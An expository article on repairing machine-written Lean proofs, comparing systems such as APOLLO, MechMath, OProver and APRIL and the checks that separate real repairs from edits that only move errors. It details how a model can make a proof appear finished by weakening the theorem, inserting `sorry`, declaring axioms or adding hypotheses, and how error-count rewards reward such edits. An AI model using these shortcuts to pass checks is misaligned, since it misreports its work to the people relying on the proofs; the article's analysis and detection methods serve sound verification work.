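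With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Adapt proved 651 of 1,720 theorems drawn from the histories of real Rocq projects. Choosing among the three strategies at random proved 605, and rewriting alone proved 519. Most of the gain over rewriting alone therefore came from having the other strategies, and the rest from choosing well among them.

In a sample of 100 unproved theorems, Lu and colleagues attributed 39 failures to the wrong strategy. In another 15, the system either proposed only trivial lemmas or failed to prove the ones it proposed. Adapt passes a new lemma on to the next attempt only if Rocq accepts a proof of it. This keeps out false lemmas, but weak ones get through most easily. The prompt asks for "new, non-trivial properties", but Rocq can't check that, so a lemma like 0 ≤ x² would pass.

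### Changing the theorem itself

Weakening an intermediate claim usually makes a later step of the proof fail, because the theorem still has to follow from that claim. If the model weakens the theorem itself, there may be no later step to fail. In the example, changing the goal from 9 ≤ y to 0 ≤ y would let edit B compile without an error. Many systems therefore prevent the model from changing the target statement.

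Xu and colleagues let their model write only the body of the proof and keep the text before and after it fixed. Before Lean runs, a checker rejects any attempt that changes the fixed text, adds commands outside the proof, or contains `sorry` or a new axiom. An attempt that passes succeeds only if Lean then accepts the complete file without placeholders.

The rules let the model restate claims inside the proof. They expressly allow helper claims that are stronger or more general than the goal requires, provided the model proves them. Edit B also follows the rules, because it changes only the tactics, and it fails only when Lean reaches the last line.

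*Goedel-Architect* lets the model write out the theorem when it drafts a plan. A program then compares the statement with the original and rejects it if anything but the spacing differs. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which has models write certificates and proofs for Lean to check, locks the definitions as well as the theorem. This closes another loophole, because changing the definition of a term can change what a theorem means without changing its wording.

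*LLM2Cert* also lets the model give up. After a failed proof, the model must either return a new proof or explain exactly what prevents it from completing the task. In the compiler project, such an explanation would have revealed the problem with the fuel bound before the model built anything on the weakened statement.

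## Introducing helper facts without proof

A system that locks the theorem's statement still lets the model add statements of its own. If the model can't prove a step, it can state the step as a separate fact, leave that fact unproved, and use it where the old proof failed. Call this edit C:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  have aux : ∀ t : ℝ, 3 ≤ t → 9 ≤ t^2 := by
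    sorry
  have h1 : 9 ≤ x^2 := aux x hx
  rw [hy]
  exact h1
```

The helper fact `aux` is the claim that 9 ≤ t² for every real number t with 3 ≤ t. Applying it to x and `hx` gives `h1`, and the last two lines work as before. The original proof lacked only a reason why 9 ≤ x², and the new script still lacks one. Lean nevertheless reports no errors, only a warning about the placeholder, so the result looks better than edit B, which still had a type mismatch.

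The helper restates the theorem. The theorem follows from the helper in three lines, and the helper follows from the theorem by taking x = t and y = t², so Edit C is a shallow repair. A later round could finish the proof by replacing `sorry` with `intro t ht`, which introduces t and its hypothesis, and then `nlinarith`. But `nlinarith` would also have worked in the original `h1` line.

### How a helper can enter unproved

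The original example proof already contained an unproved helper. When part of a proof fails, Lean logs an error and can fill the gap with a placeholder, which Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry* calls synthetic. That is why `exact h1` caused no error even though the proof of `h1` had failed. Lean omits the usual warning for a synthetic placeholder because it has already logged an error. Edit C replaces Lean's placeholder with one the model wrote, so Lean reports a warning instead of an error.

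A model can also declare the helper as an axiom, outside the proof:

```lean
axiom aux : ∀ t : ℝ, 3 ≤ t → 9 ≤ t^2
```

Lean reports neither an error nor a warning when a helper fact is declared as an axiom instead of proved. According to Lean's *Axioms*, any well-formed statement can be an axiom, and a false one undermines the proofs that use it.

Finally, the model can add the helper fact to the theorem's hypotheses. Lean then accepts a complete proof of a different theorem, which applies only if someone supplies the missing fact. In a 2022 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Yakov Pechersky proved 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2, and Lean listed no axioms for the result. If the model adds the hypothesis to a helper lemma instead, the proof must still supply the fact wherever it applies that lemma.

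The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms behind a theorem, and it treats these cases differently:

| How the helper enters | What Lean reports | What `#print axioms` adds to the list |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A warning | `sorryAx` |
| Proof that fails | An error | `sorryAx` |
| New axiom | Nothing | The name of the axiom |
| Extra hypothesis in the theorem | Nothing | Nothing |

### Building a proof around placeholders

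People who write long Lean proofs make edits like C on purpose. They state the intermediate facts with placeholders for the proofs, check that the theorem follows from them, and then prove them one at a time. Several systems now do this automatically with failed machine-written proofs.

*APOLLO* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) describes a repair procedure that starts from a complete proof that Lean has rejected. The system first corrects surface errors, such as keywords from the previous version of Lean. A module called the Sorrifier then compiles the proof and finds the failing line or block. It deletes a line if the surrounding block may work without it, deletes a block if all of it is malformed, and inserts `sorry` if a block compiles but leaves goals open. It repeats this until the file compiles.

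Next, APOLLO tries standard tactics on each placeholder, including `nlinarith`, `ring` and `simp`. If they fail, it turns the placeholder into a separate lemma with the hypotheses available at that point and samples 32 proofs of the lemma from the language model. Failed proofs go through the same steps, down to a depth that the user sets. Finally, APOLLO reassembles the proof and checks that no placeholder remains.

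In the example proof, the Sorrifier would presumably replace the failing `linarith` with `sorry`. By itself that is a shallow repair, but the next step is to try `nlinarith` on the placeholder, and this completes the proof without another call to the language model.

Ospanov and colleagues tested APOLLO on the 244 problems in the test set of miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. The prover Goedel-Prover-SFT had solved 64.7% of the test problems with 25,600 samples per problem, and with APOLLO it solved 65.6% with an average of 362. The general-purpose model o3-mini went from 3.3% to 40.2%, but this comparison somewhat overstates APOLLO's benefit because the lower figure is for a single attempt. With 32 attempts, o3-mini alone solved 24.6%, still well below the 40.2% it solved with APOLLO using an average of 8 samples.

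Most of the benefit came from filling in the placeholders. Another prover, Kimina-Prover, solved 63.1% of the problems without APOLLO. Trying standard tactics on the placeholders raised this only to 63.5%, so few gaps were routine. Asking the model to prove the extracted lemmas raised it to 69.3%, and doing both raised it to 75.0%. Ospanov and colleagues note that the method depends on a sound initial outline and is less likely to repair a proof that takes the wrong approach.

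*MechMath* places its placeholders more carefully. A single fault in a Lean proof often causes many errors in correct code further down, so replacing every failing piece at once would discard good work. The system therefore handles only the innermost reported error, then recompiles the proof before changing anything else. If the error is inside a `have`, the system replaces its proof and keeps its statement. If the error is outside any `have`, the system cuts the proof off there and closes the remaining goal with `sorry`.

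This process starts only after a model has written an informal proof, translated it into Lean and failed to correct it in up to four repair rounds. For each placeholder, the model selects the relevant hypotheses and writes a self-contained subgoal. Lean checks that the subgoal is well formed, and the model, in a separate role as verifier, judges whether it fits the original proof and could be true. Proved subgoals go back into the proof, and the whole process repeats for any that remain unproved.

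In its stronger configuration, MechMath solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, with an average cost of $18.50 and an average time of 114 minutes. The paper also compares it with simpler strategies on the first four problems, with a limit of 128 model calls for each. Restarting after every failure solved none, ordinary repair rounds solved three, and MechMath solved all four. On problem A4, ordinary repair cost $55.70 and MechMath cost $19.90. Four problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that isolating a gap can help even though doing so proves nothing by itself.

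The technique is now available as a ready-made tool. *sorry2lemma*, from the company Axiom, documents a command that turns placeholders, and unsolved goals at the site of an error, into separate lemmas. In September 2026 Axiom added an option called `insert_sorries`, which inserts placeholders, to its proof repair tool. A program that counted this option's output as a successful repair would be counting proofs with placeholders in them.

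### When an unproved helper is progress

Adding unproved helper facts advances a proof if the facts are enough to prove the goal, are all true, and are together easier to prove than the goal.

Lean can check whether the helpers are enough to prove the goal. If the file compiles without errors and the only placeholders are in the helpers' proofs, the rest of the script correctly derives the goal from them. Edit C passes this check, but so would a script whose only helper is `False`, since anything follows from `False`.

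Lean does not check whether an unproved helper is true. *MechMath* gives an example from problem A2 of the 2025 Putnam competition, where the model needed the inequality y(π − y)/π ≤ sin y for y between 0 and π/2. It planned to go through the middle term 2y/π:

y(π − y)/π ≤ 2y/π ≤ sin y

The second inequality is a standard fact, and the two together give the result. But for positive y, the first inequality requires π − y ≤ 2, so it fails when y is between 0 and about 1.14. At y = 0.5, the left side is about 0.421 and the middle term is about 0.318. The Sorrifier had put a placeholder on this step, so the proof compiled even though the step could not be proved. The verifier found the counterexample, and the system went back to revise the whole proof instead of trying to prove the subgoal.

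The verifier flagged logical errors in 1.2% to 1.5% of subgoals on three of the paper's four benchmarks, and in about 7% on the fourth, a set of 40 number theory problems. At least some of the difference may come from the problems themselves, since the paper identifies four of the 40 as faulty. These figures depend on a language model's judgement, so they leave out any false subgoals it missed.

The hardest condition to check is that the helpers are easier than the goal, and edit C fails it. *MechMath* has a rule for the most obvious failures. If a subgoal produces a nested subgoal identical to itself, the system counts this as no progress and tries to prove the original subgoal directly, giving up after a set number of such retries. A literal comparison would probably miss edit C, because `aux` is about every t, while the theorem is about x and y.

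Another of the paper's examples has a helper that clearly meets all the conditions. The theorem is that any number with remainder 3 on division by 4 has a prime factor with the same remainder. At one point in the proof, n + 1 = ab for natural numbers a and b, and the remaining placeholder is for the claim 0 < b. This claim is true because n + 1 is positive, and it is far easier to prove than the theorem.

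### Three repairs from OProver

*OProver* prints the code for three repairs before and after one repair round. The code is abridged, and the paper doesn't include Lean's output for the revised versions, so judging them requires working through the mathematics.

**Putnam 1963, problem A3.** The first attempt uses `False` as its helper. `False` would prove the theorem, but it can't be derived from the theorem's hypotheses, because they can all hold together, for example when n is 1 and the functions f and y are both zero. The attempt introduces three further facts on the way to `False`, but each has the conclusion `True`, so they don't help derive it.

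The paper calls the failure "purely local" and attributes it to the misuse of `decide`. But the printed feedback contains a second error, where Lean could not prove `False`. Correcting the use of `decide` would fix the type mismatch but not this error. Deleting the whole block, as the model did, was better because it removed an impossible proof obligation.

The remaining placeholder is no easier to prove than the theorem. The code that the paper calls a scaffold compiles, but it contains no intermediate claim or case split for a later round to build on.

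**Problem A1 of the 1986 Putnam** is to find the greatest value of x³ − 3x when x⁴ + 36 ≤ 13x². According to the paper, the first attempt lacked explicit bounds, and the revision supplied them. The new helper fact, 4 ≤ y² ≤ 9 (with y in place of x), meets all the conditions because it follows quickly from the constraint and, with the case split on the sign of y, is enough to prove the upper bound of 18.

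The first attempt may have been closer to success than this account suggests. It already contained the claim x ≤ 3, and the upper bound follows from that alone:

x³ − 3x − 18 = (x − 3)(x² + 3x + 6)

The second factor is always positive, so the product is at most 0 when x ≤ 3. The printed feedback lists x³ − 3x ≤ 18 among the facts available when `linarith` failed, though this doesn't show that the bound had been proved, because Lean makes a helper available even when its proof has failed. The failed step was meant to prove the same bound for f(x), which is defined as x³ − 3x, so the only obstacle may have been that `linarith` did not unfold the definition. If so, the revision was sound, but a much smaller edit would have worked too.

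Both versions end with a placeholder whose goal is formally the entire theorem. By then, however, the upper bound is among the available facts, so the proof only has to show that the expression reaches 18. It does so at x = 3, where x³ − 3x = 27 − 9 and both sides of the constraint are 117. In problem A3, the last placeholder also has the entire theorem as its goal, but the proof has added no useful facts. A program that checked only the goals would therefore treat an almost finished proof and an unstarted one alike, so it would also have to check the available hypotheses.

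**Putnam 1992 problem A1** states that a function f on the integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n, f(f(n + 2) + 2) = n and f(0) = 1 exactly when f(n) = 1 − n. The harder direction is to derive the formula from the conditions. The first attempt had the right plan, which was to find a rule linking f(n + 2) to f(n) and then treat even and odd numbers separately. But it left out the negative cases of its inductions, and for odd numbers it tried to start from f(0) = 1 alone, when it needed f(1).

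The revision fills in much of this. Taking n = 0 in the first condition gives f(1) = 0. That condition also means that f never takes the same value twice. Since f(f(n + 2) + 2) and f(f(n)) both equal n, it follows that

f(n + 2) + 2 = f(n).

Three placeholders remain, standing in for proofs that f(n) + n = 1 when n is even and non-negative, even and negative, or odd. These cases cover all the integers, and the claim is true in each. The missing proofs are routine inductions that only have to be written out. Adding n to both sides of the rule shows that f(n) + n keeps the same value when n increases by 2, and it equals 1 at both n = 0 and n = 1.

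According to the paper, the main improvement was a structure that later rounds could build on, and the mathematics supports this. Counting placeholders is a poor way to judge a repair. The printed first attempt had none and the revision has three, yet the revision is much closer to a proof. In problem A3, the number went from none to one without any progress.

### What `#print axioms` can and cannot show

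Suppose the model makes the helper from edit C a separate lemma:

```lean
theorem sq_bound (t : ℝ) (ht : 3 ≤ t) : 9 ≤ t^2 := by
  sorry

theorem nine_le_y (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  rw [hy]
  exact sq_bound x hx

#print axioms nine_le_y
```

Lean now attaches its warning to `sq_bound`, and `nine_le_y` looks finished. The Lean reference manual cautions that blue double check marks appear beside a theorem even when it depends on something incomplete.

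The last line of the code shows the gap by listing `sorryAx` for `nine_le_y`, because the command also checks what the lemma depends on. The manual recommends checking that the list contains only `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

The list is much less informative for an unfinished proof. It includes `sorryAx` once, whether the theorem depends on one placeholder or twenty. It would also be the same if `sq_bound` claimed 10 ≤ t², which is false at t = 3, and the proof of `nine_le_y` used that instead. The list doesn't distinguish a placeholder for a line of arithmetic from one for the whole theorem, so the revised proofs of the 1963 and 1986 problems would look alike. The original example proof and edit C would also give the same result, since both depend on `sorryAx`. Finding out whether a helper is false requires another method, such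 as a search for counterexamples.

Declaring the helpers as axioms makes the list more specific. Eric Wieser suggested this in a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive as an easy way to check whether a theorem depends on a doubtful fact. A repair system could do the same while building a proof, and the list would then name every helper that is still unproved. But a shorter list would not necessarily mean progress, because a model could replace two easy helpers with a hard one.

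Extra hypotheses don't appear in the list at all, which is another reason to lock the theorem's statement.

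## Errors that move and errors that were hidden

A model repairing an unfinished proof has little to go on besides the text and Lean's list of errors. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean a better proof, because the list's length depends on how far Lean got before it stopped and on how the script is laid out. The list can grow after a good edit or stay the same length after a useless one.

### Where Lean stops and where it carries on

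Suppose the model forgets a bracket in the example proof:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  have h1 : 9 ≤ x^2 := by linarith
  rw [hy
  exact h1
```

Lean can't parse this. According to the notes on Lean's parser, it then skips ahead to the next command keyword, such as `theorem` or `example`. It never checks the last line, and in a long proof it might leave dozens of lines unchecked.

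The failed `linarith` comes before the missing bracket, so one might still expect to see it in the list. Lean does keep the part of the text that it managed to parse, so that it can give some feedback on unfinished work. But once Lean has logged a parse error, it doesn't show further errors, as Kyle Miller explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). He suggested a setting, `showPartialSyntaxErrors`, that turns this suppression off. (Lean discards messages from some of its linters, which are style checks, under the same rule.)

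By default, Lean should report one error, about the bracket. After the model adds the bracket, Lean again reports one error, now about `linarith`. The edit was correct, and the `linarith` fault was a hidden error, which is a fault already in the proof that Lean doesn't report until an earlier error is fixed.

Text that parses can also hide errors. The Lean Language Reference compares a failing tactic to an exception, which passes outward until something handles it. Nothing handles a failure on an ordinary line of a script, so Lean abandons the rest of the block. Elsewhere, Lean fills the gap with a placeholder and continues, as it did after the failed proof of `h1` in the original example. It does the same for `case`, a tactic that works on one named goal. According to the documentation of Lean's tactic framework, `cases`, which splits a proof into branches, can do so too for branches left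 unproved.

| Fault | What Lean does next | What the list may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Parse error | Skips to the next command | Every other error in the proof |
| Tactic fails on an ordinary line | Abandons the rest of the block | Errors further down the block |
| Tactic fails in the proof of a `have`, or inside `case` | Fills the gap and continues | Later errors in that inner proof |
| Unknown name in the statement of a claim | Puts a placeholder in the statement | Later errors that mention the statement |
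| Tactic fails inside `try` | Continues | The failure itself |

The fourth row follows from another remark Miller made in the same thread, that Lean also suppresses some later messages based on the placeholders it has inserted. If a claim mentions an unknown variable z, Lean may therefore hide a type mismatch involving the claim until the model corrects the name.

Tactics can also log an error without failing. In a 2023 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, two such tactics on consecutive lines each produce an error, and `try` does not silence them. The `first` tactic tries several tactics until one succeeds, so Lean has to turn off error recovery inside it. Otherwise, a failure that Lean had recovered from would look like a success. Miller describes this behavior in another 2023 thread in the archive.

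A model can misuse `try` to replace one error message with another without advancing the proof. If it writes `by try linarith` in the `have` line of the example, the `linarith` error disappears, but Lean reports unsolved goals because the block ends with 9 ≤ x² still open.

### One fault, two messages

The list can also be too long. Here the theorem has a second conclusion, 3x ≤ y, and the intermediate claim is the useless one from edit B:

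```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) :
    9 ≤ y ∧ 3 * x ≤ y := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x^2 := by positivity
  constructor
  case left => linarith
  case right => linarith
```

The `constructor` line splits the goal into its two halves. Both calls to `linarith` fail, and Lean reports an error at each but accepts the line at fault. If the model changes the claim to 3x ≤ x² and proves it with `nlinarith`, both errors disappear, because everything else is linear.

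Without the two `case` labels, the script would have `linarith` on two ordinary lines. Lean would stop at the first and report one error. The proof would have the same fault and the same open obligations, so a reward or progress measure based on the error count would change only because the layout did.

### A good fix that triples the count

The next script is meant to show that (x − 3)(x + 3), which equals x² − 9, is not negative. Its plan is sensible, but it contains four mistakes.

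```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  rw [← hy]
  have h1 : 0 ≤ x - 3 := by omega
  have h2 : 0 ≤ (x - 3) * (x + 3) := by linarith
  exact h2
```

Lean reports only one of these errors. The arrow in the first line makes `rw` look for x² and replace it with y, but the goal 9 ≤ y contains no x². The tactic fails on an ordinary line, so Lean never runs the other three lines.

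Removing the arrow is the correct repair. The goal becomes 9 ≤ x², as the plan requires, and Lean now reports three errors:

- `omega` can't prove `h1`, because it doesn't work with real numbers.
- `linarith` can't prove `h2`, because that takes a product of two facts.
- `exact h2` gives a type mismatch, because `h2` still has to be multiplied out.

All three have short fixes. `linarith` proves `h1`, the term `mul_nonneg h1 (by linarith)` proves `h2`, and `nlinarith [h2]` closes the goal. One mistake at the top had blocked a nearly finished proof, and the list now shows exactly what is left to do.

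Suppose the model had replaced the first line with `linarith` instead. The error from the failed rewrite would disappear, but Lean would report that `linarith` found no contradiction, so the error count would stay at one and the other three mistakes would remain hidden. Replacing the whole script with `sorry` would reduce the count to zero. Ranking the three edits by number of errors, fewest first, would therefore put them in exactly the wrong order.

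### Caused or revealed

An edit can cause a new error by breaking a line that used to work, or it can reveal an error that was hidden. The three errors above had been hidden. `omega` would have failed on those real numbers whatever the first line did. Edit B, by contrast, caused the type mismatch, since `exact h1` worked with the old claim but not with the new one.

The two differ in whether the line would have failed before the edit if Lean had reached it with the goal it was written for. The error's position doesn't distinguish them, because in both cases the new error can be further down than the old one. A rule that rewards moving the first error down the page would therefore also reward edit B.

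Sometimes the structure of the script shows whether an edit caused a new error or revealed a hidden one. An edit that changes only the proof of a `have` can't break a later line, except perhaps by using up the time limit. It can't reveal an error there either, unless it fixes a parse error, because Lean had already continued past the `have`. Outside these two cases, a new error elsewhere means the model also changed something else.

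Often the model writes a new proof, so an error in it has no old line to be compared with. When Wang and colleagues first tried to collect natural examples of repairs, they had one prover attempt theorems and gave its failures to another, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which typically started again from scratch. They dropped the method because it produced new proofs instead of corrections. In such cases, the only useful comparison is between what the two versions leave unproved.

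### Errors far from their cause

Wang and colleagues built the APRIL training set by damaging correct proofs, so the location of each fault is known in advance. They started from 39,492 theorems with proofs that Lean accepted and produced 260,125 broken versions, keeping only those for which Lean reported an error.

The most common kind of damage replaces the name of one lemma with the name of a related lemma, found with a search engine. Wang and colleagues note that the resulting error may surface far from the change. A constructed example shows how:

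```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (hx : 3 ≤ x) (hy : y = x^2) : 9 ≤ y := by
  have h1 := sq_nonneg (x - 3)
  rw [hy]
  linarith
```

This proof is correct. The lemma `sq_nonneg` gives 0 ≤ (x − 3)², and once the square is multiplied out, the rest is linear. If we replace `sq_nonneg` with `abs_nonneg`, which says that an absolute value is never negative, Lean still accepts the `have` line. That line doesn't state its claim, so Lean infers it from the lemma, here 0 ≤ |x − 3|. The error appears two lines later, where `linarith` fails without 0 ≤ (x − 3)².

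The model could repair this proof by restoring the lemma or by changing the last line to `nlinarith`, which finds the missing product itself and makes `h1` unnecessary. The line with the error is therefore sometimes a good place to fix a fault that lies elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues don't measure how often the error and its cause are on different lines. In many of the proofs the two can't be far apart, because almost two thirds of the theorems come from two sources whose proofs average about three and four lines. The proofs written by human experts, a fifth of the total, average 51 lines and nine intermediate claims, so an error in them can be much further from its cause.

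The tactic changes also create hidden errors. Each altered proof has up to three swapped tactics, and the prompt for explaining its failure includes a warning that Lean's message may reflect only the first swap.

### What APRIL's repair rates count

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, on APRIL and compared it with Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a specialised prover eight times as large that was not trained on APRIL. They tested repair on 1,835 broken proofs of 200 theorems kept out of training. Each model received the proof and the error and had one attempt to fix each proof.

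| Damage | Broken proofs in APRIL | Repaired by the tuned 4B model | Repaired by Goedel-Prover-V2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lemma swapped for a related one | 154,870 | 26.8% | 23.0% |
| One to three tactics swapped for similar ones | 62,150 | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Everything after a random line rewritten by a language model | 24,786 | 13.2% | 32.6% |
| One line rewritten by a language model | 18,319 | 16.0% | 28.5% |
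| All | 260,125 | 27.4% | 26.8% |

Without tuning, the 4B model repaired 1.1%. Goedel-Prover-V2 normally makes repeated attempts, so the near tie is weak evidence of which model is the better prover.

The overall figures also don't show that the tuned model does better on the two mechanical swaps and much worse on errors that a language model wrote. Tuning a different model, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, had a similar effect. Its rate on swapped lemmas rose from 12.7% to 36.8%, while its rate on single rewritten lines went from 20.0% to 18.5%. The samples of model-written errors are small (200 single lines and 144 longer passages), but these errors are presumably the closest to those a repair loop has to fix. Much of the gain from tuning may come from learning to reverse the swaps.

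This test counts a repair as successful if the result compiles. A proof with `sorry` or a correct proof of a different theorem would also compile, and the paper mentions no check for either. In another abandoned experiment, Wang and colleagues asked a model to introduce a single error while preserving the statement, and it sometimes changed the theorem. The tuned models probably rarely use `sorry`, since they learned from finished proofs. Still, the rates are best read as upper limits on how many of the original theorems the models proved.

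Another result suggests that Lean's message leaves out information a model could use. Wang and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek, the failing proofs with a written explanation of each error. It repaired 4% of them with explanations from the untuned 4B model and 29% with explanations from the tuned one. The better explanations may just have given away more of the answer. But the tuned model had learned from explanations whose author could see what the original proof had used, for the swapped lemmas and tactics, and an error message doesn't contain that information.

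### Repairing one step at a time

Hidden errors are mainly a problem for systems that write the whole proof at once. Deng and colleagues avoid most of them by repairing individual tactics during a search. At each step, a small model generates K tactics, and Lean runs each one separately. If Lean rejects a tactic, a repair model receives the goal, the tactic and the error, and generates a replacement. Later tactics have not been written yet, so the rejected tactic cannot hide errors in them.

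With K = 8 and one repair per tactic, the search solved 38.7% of the 1,990 theorems, compared with 34.8% without repair. Repair raised the average time per theorem from 201 to 367 seconds, but when both versions had the same time, it still added 2.8 percentage points at the full 600-second limit. The search with repair failed on 6 theorems that it had solved without repair. Deng and colleagues attribute these losses to the extra time, which pushed some theorems past the limit, so the losses aren't evidence that repairs damaged working proofs.

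Further repairs of the same tactic added little. Across the four values of K that Deng and colleagues tried, the first repair accounted for 84% to 96% of the net gain from three repairs. On a second benchmark of 89 competition problems, with a weaker search, allowing two repairs per tactic raised the number solved from 17 to 28, with no losses.

Repair worked for 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress and 13.2% of misapplied `apply` and `exact` steps, but for only 4.7% of failed rewrites and 0.8% of unsolved goals and timeouts.

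The counts of valid steps and solved theorems support a weak lower limit on useful repairs, but not a rate of shallow ones. Each of the 83 newly solved theorems presumably needed at least one repaired step, so at least 83 or so of the 5,543 valid steps contributed to a proof. The effect of the rest is unknown. Some may have led to a proof state that another candidate had already reached, and others may have made real progress on a theorem before the search ran out of time.

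The repair model in this study was trained on a version of APRIL without explanations. Wang and colleagues report that this kind of training raised the 4B model's repair rate to 31.2% of damaged proofs, where success meant that the whole proof compiled. In this study, a repair only had to be a valid next step, yet the rate was 6.2%. Part of the drop may come from using a model trained on whole proofs to repair single steps. But a damaged proof also has a correct version close by, while a tactic proposed during a search may not. If the original step was a bad idea, a model can at best produce a step that Lean accepts.

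### Feedback still helps

Error messages are still useful. When Ma and colleagues removed the repair rounds from *OProver*, results got worse on all five benchmarks, including PutnamBench. For the 32B model, the share of solved problems fell from 33.2% to 25.8% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, and from 93.3% to 88.4% on miniF2F.

The version with repair rounds also used much more computation. It reached its 11.3% on PutnamBench with a total budget of 256 attempts, eight times as many as the version without feedback.

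Another comparison in the paper suggests that extra attempts don't explain the whole gain. The model solved 6.4% of PutnamBench with only 8 attempts in total, divided between new starts and repair rounds in whatever way worked best, and 7.0% with 32 separate attempts and no feedback. On the other four benchmarks, its score with 8 attempts and repair was also within one percentage point of its score with 32 attempts and no repair. The comparison slightly favors repair, because the best division was chosen after the results were in and later rounds have longer prompts.

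With the budget fixed at 256 attempts, going from 8 to 16 repair rounds per run lowered the PutnamBench result from 11.3% to 10.7%, though 16 rounds worked best on the easier benchmarks. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to having fewer fresh starts, which matter more when each run is unlikely to succeed. Late rounds that only move an error around would have the same effect, and the totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

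*ProofRepairBench* is a benchmark of 127 hard proof-repair problems in Lean, each with an incorrect proof and its error message. According to the abstract, proofs written in one go are rarely free of errors but may be easy to repair. The abstract also mentions practical lessons from testing several models and strategies, but gives no success rates. The task is to produce a correct proof, so a score would show how often repair succeeds, but not what the unsuccessful edits did.

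The other studies don't classify their unsuccessful edits either. Someone could classify a sample by hand from the corpus behind *OProver*, which includes 280,000 single-round revisions, each with the failed proof, Lean's messages and the next version. Such a sample would probably understate the problem, because Ma and colleagues took the revisions for their training set from runs that ended in a proof. It would omit runs in which an error kept moving until the budget ran out.

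## Tests that tell a real repair from a moved error

Anyone sorting a sample of *OProver*'s revisions by hand would need a test that doesn't depend on which errors Lean reported. Lean can show in seconds what remains to be proved and whether proving it would be enough for the theorem. It is harder to tell whether what remains is easier to prove than what remained before the revision. The most direct way to find out is to have a prover try many times to finish the proof.

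### Comparing the open obligations

The easiest test to run needs only the proof before and after the edit. A program replaces every failing step in both versions with `sorry` so that Lean can run to the end of the script. The goals at these placeholders, with their hypotheses, are what remains to be proved. If they are the same in both versions, the edit changed only the text of the proof.

The original example has one open goal, 9 ≤ x², with `hx` and `hy` available. Edit A leaves no open goals. In edit B, the placeholder goes on the last line, where the goal is again 9 ≤ x². The only new hypothesis, 0 ≤ x², doesn't help prove it, so the comparison shows that edit B only moved the error.

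The number of remaining obligations is as misleading as the number of errors. In the script that began with `rw [← hy]`, removing the arrow raised the error count from one to three. Before the edit, the placeholder stands in for the failed rewrite and therefore for the whole theorem, 9 ≤ y. Afterwards, three obligations remain, each with a one-line proof: 0 ≤ x − 3, 0 ≤ (x − 3)(x + 3), and 9 ≤ x² with the second as a hypothesis.

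That result depends on how the program handles a failing line. It could delete the bad rewrite instead of replacing it, as APOLLO's Sorrifier does with some lines. The rest of the old script would then run and also leave three obligations, the last being 9 ≤ y instead of 9 ≤ x². By that rule the edit achieved very little, which is arguably fairer, since the plan was already in the old script and the edit only let Lean reach it. The program has to use the same rule for both versions.

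A program can also try automation before falling back on a placeholder. The search system in *VERITAS* (2026) replaces the step at Lean's first error with a fixed combination of tactics, including `linarith`, `nlinarith` and `omega`, keeps the rest of the proof, and checks it again. If the proof now fails further down, more of its beginning has been verified, but the same is true after edit B. A separate Critic scores each new state.

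Edit C gets past a simple comparison of the lists, because its obligation looks new.

Extra hypotheses can also mislead. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) includes a failed attempt at a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about functions on the integers satisfying f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model wrote out the equation for nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed. A placeholder in place of `omega` would have nine more hypotheses than one at the start, but each is a special case of the equation already available. Kim and Yun acknowledge that these steps were valid but made no meaningful progress.

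### Assuming the new claim

If the edit changed an intermediate claim, the next test is to replace the claim's proof with `sorry` and compile the rest. This shows whether the new claim is enough where it is used. Edit B fails this test because 0 ≤ x² doesn't match the goal on the last line. The old claim is worth testing the same way, since a failure there means the fault predates the edit.

A failure may also be superficial. For example, the sound restatement 0 ≤ (x − 3)(x + 3) breaks `exact h1`, but trying a few tactics at the failing line would fix it. That would also make edit B compile, because `nlinarith` can close the goal there without `h1`, so the program should delete the claim and try once more. If the rest still compiles, the proof didn't need the claim.

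*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) makes the similar but more general point that a proof step can be true in isolation and still be unusable for the current goal.

Claims that are too strong, such as `False` or 9 ≤ y, also pass this test. Passing doesn't show that the edit does what someone wanted, either. In *APE-Bench I*, Xin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models written instructions for changing files in Lean's mathematics library and had a language model judge the changes that compiled. With 16 attempts per task, o3-mini produced a compiling change for 20.1% of the tasks, but one that the judge also accepted for only 8.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, the two figures were 18.8% and 18.0%. Those models are from early 2025, and many of the tasks involve new material instead of repairs, so the gap may be a different size for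 failed proofs.

### Comparing the old and new claims

Automation can often determine whether two claims imply each other. The program gives a tactic the old claim as a hypothesis and the new one as the goal, and then swaps them:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h_old : 9 ≤ x^2) : 0 ≤ x^2 := by nlinarith   -- succeeds
example (x : ℝ) (h_new : 0 ≤ x^2) : 9 ≤ x^2 := by nlinarith   -- fails
```

So edit B weakened the claim. The result would be different with `hx` in the context, because `nlinarith` would prove 9 ≤ x² from `hx` without using the new claim. When the context is enough to prove both claims, each trivially implies the other.

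The test needs the context because some sound restatements depend on it. For example, the two placements of the coercion arrow in a − b agree only when b ≤ a. It is better to keep the full context and run the tactic on the old claim first, without the new claim. If the tactic succeeds, the old claim is proved and no comparison is needed. If it fails, any later success with the new claim added must have used the new claim. For example, `linarith` fails to prove 9 ≤ x² by itself and still fails with 0 ≤ x² added, but succeeds with 0 ≤ (x − 3)(x + 3) added.

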